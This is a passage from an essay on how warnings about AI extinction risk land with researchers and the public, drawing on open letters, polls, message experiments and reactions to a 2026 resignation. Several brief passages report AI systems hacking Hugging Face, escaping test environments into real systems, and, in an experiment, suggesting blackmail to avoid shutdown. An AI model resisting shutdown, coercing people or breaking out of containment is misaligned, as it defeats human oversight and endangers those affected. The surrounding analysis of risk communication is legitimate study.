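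The 22-word statement, published on 30 May 2023, puts extinction from AI in the same class of dangers as pandemics and nuclear war, and says that reducing the risk should be a "global priority". It proposes no policy and gives no date or probability, so someone who put the risk at 1 percent could sign it as honestly as someone who put it at 50 percent.

The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning had also signed. A student who had learned the subject from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook could no longer say that nobody serious in the field held the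 view. However, Meta's leaders did not sign, and a list of supporters doesn't show how many people refused.

The median risk estimate in the AI Impacts surveys was 5 percent both before and after the statement. We would expect this if the statement made people readier to speak without changing their beliefs, but also if most researchers ignored it.

### Employees speak in July 2026

By July 2026 the people asking for caution included many of those building the most advanced systems. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone, so it asked for an international effort to make a joint slowdown possible. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the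 chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

The statement came out shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) quotes Krueger's guess that many people signed out of a "general sense of uneasiness" with several causes. As in 2023, people had new evidence and the example of colleagues at the same time.

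The letter's wording made it easy to sign. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, notes that it asks for preparation without asking anyone to slow down yet, speaks of "pacing" instead of a pause, and doesn't spell out the threat to human existence. The 2023 statement had named extinction but made no specific request. Both seem to have attracted a wide range of signatories by leaving out what some of them would have found too extreme.

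Nate Soares thought this statement was still "softpedaling". It opens by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future but that this is "not guaranteed". In his view, the real disagreement among experts is whether AI's chance of destroying civilization is 2 to 20 percent or above 90 percent. He argued that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately, and the engineers would look bad if they began a joint statement by praising the commutes it might make possible.

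Vague wording also limits what becomes common knowledge. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), an unofficial copy of the list, preserves the signatories' remarks. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the US and the various laboratories see that the others also think "we need to slow this down". But Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed the same statement while saying that the current pace wasn't yet dangerous. Readers can be sure that both want the option of slowing down, but not that both want to use it. Deseret News (2026) nevertheless reported that the signatories were asking to slow AI development until people could be sure of controlling it.

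Mowshowitz quotes a rough count based on LinkedIn, in which the signatories made up only 9.8 percent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. Of the 1,134 people on akrolsmir's copy of the list, 267 signed anonymously. They added to the total, but much of the point of a public list is to let colleagues see who signed. We don't know what they feared, but it may not have been their employers' disapproval, since both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement.

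Some of those who did give their names were blunt. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Bensinger had thought researchers were too nervous to say this to their peers, but an AI company's employee could now say it publicly under her own name.

### Christiano in Toronto

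Paul Christiano helped to write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that used a cleaning robot as its example instead of extreme scenarios. In November 2026, he began public lectures organised by Hinton in Toronto with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, in *Driverless*). By takeover he meant that AI systems would control what happens on Earth, and that a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. He thought the chance was "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible.

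Christiano told Patel (2026), in the podcast episode *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of a takeover within a year looked more like 10 percent than 1 percent. He had led alignment research at OpenAI and been head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He had just joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

Christiano's career doesn't make his forecast right, and other researchers think it is far too high. But a leading company and the US government both chose him to work on the problem, which makes it hard to call him "fringe", so an opponent now has to argue that he is mistaken and ideally explain why.

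### Whether the public follows the experts

Fringe status would matter even more if people outside the field dismissed the risk because they thought experts dismissed it. Krueger recounts that when a reporter asked in 2023 whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth, the White House press secretary couldn't suppress her laughter. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) described asking at a talk by a critic of the technology industry why people who fear extinction and people who protest against data centres have so little to do with each other, and said the audience laughed.

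Neither case shows that the listeners were following experts. The poll that the Center for AI Safety cited in 2023 suggests that the press secretary may have been laughing at something most of the country believed. Pluralistic ignorance could be a factor here too. Someone who hears a room laugh at a worry has a good reason not to admit sharing it, and can't tell from the laughter how many others in the room share it.

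The fringe label can also come from people who aren't scientists. Johnston, who founded a group that monitors AI companies, collected more than 10,000 tweets from the backlash of September 2026 and found dozens of accounts, many with ties to the industry or its political allies, promoting attacks such as "doomer cult". A campaign like this can make a view seem disreputable without showing that researchers reject it.

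Someone could test whether perceived expert opinion matters by asking people how many AI researchers they think are worried, telling a random half of them what surveys of researchers found, and seeing whether that half became more concerned. Wennerberg's explanation suggests that the effect might be small. He thinks people have noticed that some experts predict extinction, but doubt that anyone who believed it would sound so calm. He cites a safety researcher at Anthropic who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent, in a tone he compares to sharing a fun fact about the staff. He says nobody doubts that protesters who chain themselves to OpenAI's gates mean it, even if they seem mad.

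## What moves the general public

Far more US voters think AI will probably cause human extinction than treat it as a political priority. The online magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27 percent thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

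The 25 percent in the title are voters who think extinction is likely but don't put AI in their top two. That leaves about 2 percent who think it is likely and rank AI that high. So about 7 percent of the voters who expect extinction put AI in their top two, compared with 5 or 6 percent of everyone else. Believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to make almost no difference to how high a voter ranks it.

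Saying that voters "don't care" about AI is a bit harsh, since a voter could rank it third. People may also not mean much by "likely". In an earlier YouGov poll, 44 percent of Americans thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 25 percent thought the same of an alien invasion, and presumably very few of them were preparing for one.

Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. The US Supreme Court's decision to end the national right to abortion was unpopular in advance, but polls didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that voters also won't care about AI until there is a crisis. That would be a problem for people who warn about extinction, because they want voters to act before the disaster. A smaller accident might persuade voters sooner, but advocates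 can't control whether or when one happens.

### Polls before and after September 2026

Several pollsters asked about the danger of AI after a resignation from Anthropic brought it into the news. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a mid-September poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. In the poll reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though they wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

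These are single readings, so they can't show how much of the concern was new. The word "concerned" is also ambiguous, since someone can be very concerned about extinction because it would be terrible, yet think it very unlikely. This may explain why 73 percent were concerned about human survival when only 27 percent of voters had called extinction likely a few months earlier.

To measure a change, a pollster has to ask a question in the same words before and after. Quinnipiac did this when it asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives.

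| When Quinnipiac asked | More harm than good | More good than harm |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% |

Opinion had turned against AI well before the September warnings and didn't move noticeably after them. The two-point fall is within the margin of error. Gallup found a similar shift earlier in 2026, when, according to Semafor, the share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good had risen from 31 percent to nearly 40 percent in a year. But these questions aren't about extinction, and a warning could frighten people about the future without changing what they think of AI in their daily lives.

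Comparing polls from different pollsters is riskier. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64 percent said so in an AP-NORC poll of 24–28 September. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives a figure of 63 percent from a Pew Research Center poll in February. The similar figures are weak evidence that opinion held steady, because 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked a speed. Leaving out the unsure raises Pew's figure to 75 percent, which would suggest a large fall by September. Pew's poll does at least show that most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast seven months before the September warnings.

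Some signs suggest that fear itself grew. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from 18–21 September in which 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of Independents and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed the warnings made that week.

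Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals worried about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. We can't credit the rise to the many warnings issued in those years, because new AI systems and a change of president came in the same period. If the trend continues, advocates will have trouble passing AI rules in any legislature where they need conservative votes. For now, most Democrats and most Republicans want the government to keep AI under human control, according to Ortutay and Sanders.

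The public wants milder measures than MIRI does. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if these slow AI down. Asked about the pace of development, 47 percent wanted companies to slow down, and 30 percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. More people also worried about humans using AI to do harm (52 percent) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33 percent).

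### A book talk at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* examines how a particular warning affected the people who heard it, which polls can't show. In March 2026, Nate Soares spent about 13 minutes at Harvard summarising *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes, using objections he had gathered from colleagues, and the audience asked questions. Attendees filled in the same anonymous survey before and after the event. Soares wrote the paper with Kestin, so he helped to assess the effect of his own talk.

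Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose two surveys could be matched, the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent. A few people switching to the next range can move the median by 20 points, because respondents chose from ranges such as 40–60 percent and 60–80 percent, and the medians are the midpoints of those ranges. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of people didn't change their answer.

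People who knew less about the subject moved more. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about it before.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

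The last row reflects only two people changing their minds. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have gained more from the objections, such as the one that language models learn from human writing and so may be better at interpreting human values.

The audience was not representative of the general public. They had chosen to attend Soares's talk about human extinction from AI, and their median estimate of the risk was already 50 percent before it began. AI researchers' median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5 percent. Before the talk, 93 percent of the audience already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, compared with 70 percent of US voters in a 2023 poll. People who found the talk's title ridiculous presumably didn't attend, and a public campaign would have to reach them too.

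There was also no control group. People who have just heard a speaker argue for a high number may feel some pressure to give one, even anonymously, and an hour spent on any question may change how they think about it. To separate these effects from the effect of the argument, Kestin and Soares would have had to send a random half of the audience to a different talk and survey everyone. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey. If some of them left because they were unimpressed, the results overstate the change. Since the second survey came straight after the event, it can't show whether the new estimates lasted a week, let alone until an election.

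### Which message works best

Random assignment solves part of this problem. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson describes a pilot study in which 100 Americans each read one of four short texts. They then rated how much the text had changed their concern about catastrophic risks and their support for regulation, from −1 (less) through 0 (no change) to 3 (much more).

| Text | Concern | Support for regulation |
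|---|---|---|
| Experts are worried | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| AI takes its goals literally | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| An analogy comparing humans to an eight-year-old | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| A story about gradually losing control | 1.88 | 2.04 |

Overall, 79 percent said they had become more concerned, after spending an average of three minutes on the exercise. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the survey asked people whether the text had changed them, and they may say yes to be polite. Nobody read an unrelated text for comparison, and twenty of the readers were Wilson's friends and family. The story did best on both measures, but with about 25 readers per text, differences this large could easily be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on distraction, which did have a control group, are better evidence that reading about extinction can make people think AI is more capable of causing it.

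Wilson paid $125.71 to recruit the 80 strangers in the sample. At that rate, recruiting 800 would cost less than $1,300, so advocates have little reason to rely on intuition when they argue about messages.

### Starting with jobs and children

Some people who fear extinction from AI think advocates should mostly talk to the public about other harms that people already care about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that politicians act on an issue when voters rank it highly, that voters don't rank AI highly, and that talking about these harms is the way to change that. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now concentrate on AI safety.

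Some writers give three reasons why talk of extinction doesn't mobilise people. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message. People underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapid AI progress seem unrealistic. And people engage most with what they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct evidence that these effects apply to AI. They also discuss an obvious counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected public opinion despite its deadly subject. They answer that viewers had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the Second World War. That is a decent answer, but it implies that the obstacle is unfamiliarity more than death, and AI is becoming more familiar every month.

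Google searches fit their argument. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked briefly when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023, but hardly anyone searched for "AI regulation". Searches for regulation rose in August 2025, when news outlets covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.

An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages for each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. A message scored well if people often picked it as the most compelling and rarely as the least. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and those about inequality and mental health did worse. Existential risk came last overall but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

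This method is good at finding people's favourites, but it always ranks something last. The ranking could have been the same whether all 18 messages would have led people to sign a petition or none would. Wording also affected the results, as one odd message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. With only three messages about extinction, we can't tell whether people disliked the subject or those sentences.

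Concern about jobs is also unlikely to put much pressure on senators. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Similarly, Quinnipiac University found in March 2026 that 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30 percent of those in work were concerned about losing their own.

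The main objection to emphasizing familiar harms is that it builds support for the wrong measures. A parent frightened by chatbots may be satisfied with an age limit. Most Americans in Quinnipiac's March poll opposed an AI data centre in their community, and the most common reasons were electricity costs and water use. Cheaper power and a better cooling system would address both complaints without changing the AI being trained inside.

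Trippenbach and colleagues accept that campaigns could stall at symbolic measures like these. They hope for broader ones, such as safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. An auditor with the access to check whether a model encourages self-harm could also check whether it tries to avoid being shut down. This is plausible, but lawmakers would have to write the law with the second check in mind. None of these measures would stop anyone from building superintelligence, so they wouldn't satisfy MIRI.

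Soares and Boaz Barak make the other objection, that diluted messages look evasive. An advocate who expects everyone to die but talks only about teenagers and chatbots is open to this charge. It is much weaker against someone who sincerely talks about both. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, worried most about self-driving trucks taking his job, but he also brought up the Terminator. He had no idea what to do about either, which may be a bigger obstacle than the choice of theme.

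### Paying video creators

Advocates have also started paying people who already have an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes an eight-week fellowship in Berkeley for experienced creators, including one who used to make videos about novels. Fellows had to devote 60 percent of their posts to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and plans to spend $100,000 a month.

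ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety, got far more views from paid partnerships than from its own YouTube channel. The channel's videos from 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration with a creator got 1.6 million and a sponsored episode of SciShow, a science channel, got 1.8 million.

Those views reflect SciShow's existing popularity, since many of its viewers would have watched an episode on another subject. The view count doesn't measure how many people stayed to the end, believed what they heard, or thought about AI again afterwards. Hank Green, who runs the channel, made the sponsored episode and has interviewed a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but he still leans towards thinking it's "silly to think AI would kill us". He says he wants his viewers to hear a variety of opinions.

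A sponsor could learn more by recruiting twice as many creators as it can afford, paying a random half of them, and surveying the viewers of both groups a month later. It could also ask viewers to rank AI among other issues, since the gap in *The Argument*'s poll was in how much AI mattered to people, not in what they believed about it.

Drew Spartz, who has more than 300,000 subscribers, made a video about an experiment in which Anthropic's chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and then it got 10 million views. The murder detail came from Anthropic's paper. But changing one word in a title can greatly increase a video's audience without making its argument any more convincing, and an AI researcher who saw only the title might well dismiss it.

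### How the public differs from researchers

The public's taste in messengers is closer to researchers' than this example suggests. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked American adults who should decide how advanced AI develops, international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations all came ahead of the companies. The institute campaigns on this subject, but its result fits Quinnipiac's. In Wilson's pilot, the text saying that experts were worried did about as well as the others, though people spent roughly half as long on it. If the public prefers to hear from independent scientists, an advocate who alienates those scientists loses some of the best messengers for reaching the public.

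Each audience also likes to hear from someone in its own world. Researchers in Gates and Burns's study preferred material by other machine learning researchers, and people who watch videos about novels presumably prefer to hear from the person who recommended the last book they read. Both groups want examples that are concrete to them. A parent can picture a child confiding in a chatbot, while an engineer wants to see how a model behaved in an experiment. The blackmail experiment could interest both, which makes it more useful than a thought experiment about paperclips.

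The public and researchers differ more sharply over technical detail, which researchers tend to like. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who now explains AI risk to the public, told the creators in Berkeley that terms such as "recursive self-improvement", meaning an AI that builds better versions of itself, mean nothing to most people. But when he tells strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die," they usually want to hear more. An engineer might too, but would probably first ask how that could happen.

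People who know more about AI don't seem to be less worried about it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50 percent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31 percent of those who knew hardly anything. In YouGov's earlier poll, 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 percent of people who never used them. When YouGov asked in March 2026 about any technology ending the human race, 43 percent of people who had worked in the technology industry were concerned, about the same as the public's 41 percent. However, none of these groups are researchers, and people are poor judges of their own knowledge.

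Knowledge does seem to make people harder to persuade. All the familiarity groups in the Harvard study started with similar estimates, so prior persuasion can't be the only reason the well-informed moved less. It seems more likely that they had already decided what they thought of the arguments. Field's researchers, who barely changed their answers after a short reading, may have done the same. A good talk can introduce newcomers to the argument, but people who have heard it before probably need new evidence.

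## Whether public warnings cost credibility with experts

Advocates fear that if they warn the public about AI risk, engineers will decide they aren't serious and stop reading what they write. Merely failing to persuade engineers would do the advocates no harm, and people who already know the arguments are hard to persuade anyway. The most direct evidence would be a record of how much researchers trusted particular advocates before and after a warning, but nobody seems to have kept one. Less direct evidence includes reactions to three prominent warnings about AI, experiments on public trust in scientists who take sides, and studies of how extreme groups affect their moderate allies.

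### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was much blunter than the institute's 2015 letter. It called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the laboratories wouldn't. It also asked whether we should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) listed Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus among the researchers who signed, while Fortune (2023) opened its report with Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

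Some of the sharpest objections to the letter calling for an AI pause came from researchers whose work it cited. Its first sentence said that extensive research had shown "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence" to pose profound risks. The footnote listed a dozen works, including *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes a reply from the paper's four listed authors. They agreed with several of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wrote that the real harms come from what people and companies are already doing with AI.

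Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut had a different complaint. She had co-written a paper on how present-day AI could worsen existential risks such as nuclear war, and she said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to do so. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that citing people only meant claiming that they endorsed the sentence with the citation. But that sentence was about human-competitive AI, and her paper was about AI that falls well short of it. A better footnote might have avoided this quarrel without changing the warning.

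The institute also made the more embarrassing mistake of accepting several fake signatures. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that these included Yann LeCun's and Xi Jinping's, and that the institute then began to verify new ones. LeCun opposed the letter. That April he and Andrew Ng held an online discussion about why the pause was a bad idea, in which LeCun said he favoured regulating products but not research.

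These reactions show that the letter annoyed some researchers, but not that the institute lost credibility with them. *Stochastic Parrots* had already criticized hype about powerful machines, and Ng had for years compared the worry to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whom the letter also cited, told Reuters that he stood by the letter.

Even people who signed the letter were critical of it. Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students, emailed 143 early signatories for *Why They're Worried*, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. They signed anyway, mostly because they wanted developers to slow down and other people to pay attention. One signatory, Peter Reiner,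 thought the letter made it somewhat easier for companies to justify being cautious. Researchers can think a warning is badly argued and still help spread it, although these interviews covered only people who had signed.

Public warnings also didn't ruin the best-known researchers who gave them. Later in 2023, the British government chose Bengio to lead what became the *International AI Safety Report*. Geoffrey Hinton, who began his own public warnings that spring, won the Nobel Prize in physics the following year for his early work on neural networks. But both men already had enormous reputations. A doctoral student who needs a job might lose offers by giving similar warnings, and those losses would go unreported.

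In 2023 some people who were worried about AI feared that if nothing terrible had happened by 2028, the politicians and scientists who had spoken up would look a bit silly just as the danger was becoming acute. Others replied that AI would keep doing impressive things, so few people would accuse the advocates of raising a false alarm. So far the second group has been closer to the truth. AI has kept improving quickly, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. The letter's choice of GPT-4 as the stopping point has held up less well, because people have since used much more powerful systems without the disaster that some had feared.

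### The superintelligence statement

In its next big appeal, on 22 October 2025, the institute asked for more but set conditions. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Bengio, Hinton and Russell among the first signatories, along with five Nobel laureates, the former national security adviser Susan Rice, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatures, and the total later passed 134,000.

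The objections in Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* come mainly from people who work on policy. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI at the White House, thought that enforcing a worldwide ban on superintelligence would require a global body with dangerous amounts of power. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, agreed and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. Tegmark replied that campaigners had rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Russell said the statement wasn't really a ban because it only asked for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers say could cause extinction.

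Ball also couldn't see how existing research would continue if nobody could build a system until scientists agreed it was safe, a concern researchers might share. He said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply said "never". Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety, was surprised because he had assumed the drafters added the condition to appeal to people like Ball. If Ball was right about himself, the softer demand put off someone it was meant to win over.

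The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that more than 1,000 experts and public figures backed the statement. As with earlier letters, we don't know how many researchers saw it and decided not to sign. Some may have objected only to the wording. When organisers struggled to get researchers to sign a statement for a ban on superintelligence, one observer suggested that researchers care more than campaigners do about whether a sentence exactly matches their beliefs. Someone who refuses for that reason may still respect the people asking.

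### September 2026

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He had worked there, and before that at OpenAI, on pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. Newsday's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) quotes him as writing that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the fears he described were not a "marketing stunt". He thought that staff at OpenAI hadn't taken in what was at stake, and that staff at Anthropic had but were racing anyway because they trusted their rivals even less.

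Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings, but *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this time senior current Anthropic employees publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote "Jacob is correct here" and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

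Coxon's boss, Dario Amodei, came close to agreeing too. *I Agree With Jacob* (Paddo, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." That weekend, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for companies to slow the rate at which they make AI more capable, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He said Anthropic had long spoken about the risks even when people accused it of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. Sam Altman and Musk responded favourably.

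Coxon warned the public in very blunt terms, and two colleagues, Hubinger and Marks, vouched for him within a day. This suggests that loud warnings don't automatically make a speaker lose the respect of technical colleagues. But Hubinger and Marks work on AI safety, at a company whose founders left OpenAI promising to be more careful, and they presumably held these views before Coxon posted anything. A chip designer or a professor of computer vision might have reacted differently.

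Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shows that someone can accept a warning without trusting the person who gives it. Karpf, who studies political communication, completely agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. He also noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He concluded that people should take Amodei just seriously enough to stop giving him so much power. Karpf still found Amodei somewhat credible about the danger, but did not trust him to regulate his own industry.

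The political reaction began on Monday 14 September, when President Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster" and dismissed the idea that robots would march into cities and get rid of everyone. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reported that he compared the fear to warnings about climate change. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported that he considered himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, wrote that this made the debate "starkly personal". The White House also shared a Pentagon account's post asking for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

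Johnston sorted the posts on X that attacked safety advocates into nine kinds. Some linked AI safety to the "woke left", and others argued that existing liability law made new rules unnecessary. Several targeted METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Versions of these arguments had long existed, but every kind became more frequent immediately after Coxon's resignation. Some of the accounts had ties to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz or to political groups that oppose regulation. Others belonged to commentators with no known ties to the industry, and a few to people on the left who think fears about safety are corporate hype.

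Johnston found these accounts by searching for the attacks, so his data can show who made them and when, but not how common the opinion was. He also didn't try to find out what researchers thought. The President and most of the commentators Johnston names aren't researchers, so their hostility isn't evidence that Coxon lost credibility in the field. It could still lead an engineer who agrees with Coxon to keep quiet for fear of similar attacks, or to start associating the subject with party politics.

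The evidence about researchers themselves comes from a few individuals. Cal Newport said the employees' warnings were his last straw, while Marcus rejected Coxon's prediction but defended him as a witness. The big surveys of AI researchers help little because their questions about extinction measured how likely or worrying respondents found it, and someone who puts the risk at 5 percent could trust MIRI completely or not at all.

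### What Baum expected in 2018

Seth Baum had predicted much of this. In 2018 he distinguished intellectual scepticism about superintelligence, which aims to understand the subject, from politicised scepticism, which has some other aim, such as avoiding regulation. His model for politicised scepticism was the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s promoted doubt about whether smoking causes cancer. He saw only hints of it in AI then. Sceptics weren't paying for advertising campaigns, and they mostly didn't attack the scholars they disagreed with. Oren Etzioni apologised after quoting a comparison of Nick Bostrom to Donald Trump.

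Baum thought this could change if rules on superintelligence threatened large profits. He also considered the opposite possibility, that AI companies would express concern to look responsible, much as an oil company might advertise the solar panels on its headquarters. Both happened in September 2026, when the heads of leading companies endorsed the idea of pacing AI, and investors and political groups with other interests attacked the people who wanted it.

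According to Baum, politicised scepticism is usually aimed at officials and the public, not scientists. This is another reason not to treat the September campaign as a measure of what researchers think. But he also described a second kind, in which researchers may dismiss talk of superintelligence to protect their field's reputation. He expected this motive to be weaker while AI was doing well. If he was right, how much credibility an advocate loses by giving a warning depends partly on the state of the field, as well as on the warning's wording.

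In *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), Baum argued that preventing false beliefs would work better than correcting them. He cited experiments in which people read a story about a fire caused by volatile chemicals. The experimenters then told them there had been no such chemicals. People accepted the correction but still blamed the chemicals when they retold the story.

He therefore suggested reaching influential people before they had made up their minds. His example was American television weather forecasters, whom several projects had taught about climate science. Forecasters know a lot about weather, and viewers assume they also understand climate. Most AI researchers are in a similar position, because journalists ask them about superintelligence though their expertise is narrower. This advice fits with talking to researchers first, since the argument would be easier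 to explain to them before they saw it in a headline.

Baum's other main suggestion was to make it embarrassing to spread falsehoods. In one experiment he cites, state legislators who received letters about how a fact-checker could damage their reputations made fewer false statements. Baum proposed that people might spread the message that Steven Pinker is "unenlightened about AI", because Pinker had claimed in 2018 that nobody was trying to build artificial general intelligence. A survey had already found 45 projects trying to do so. But Baum warned that criticising people who may build superintelligence could make them less willing to listen to concerns about safety.

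But anyone can use this method. The accounts Johnston tracked were also trying to damage the reputations of people they accused of misleading the public. Nobody can yet verify whether superintelligence would kill everyone, although fact-checkers can verify how many projects exist. Baum recognised that it is often unclear which side of such a dispute is misinformed. In those cases, a contest over reputations mostly favours whoever has more followers.

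### Trust in scientists who take sides

Researchers have tested whether scientists in other fields lose trust when they take a public position. In 2017 John Kotcher and four colleagues published an experiment with 1,235 American adults. Each participant read a short biography of an invented climate scientist and one of six Facebook posts by him. In the post, he either reported a recent finding, described the risks of climate change, discussed the pros and cons of different policies, urged action in general terms, called for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, or called for more nuclear power plants.

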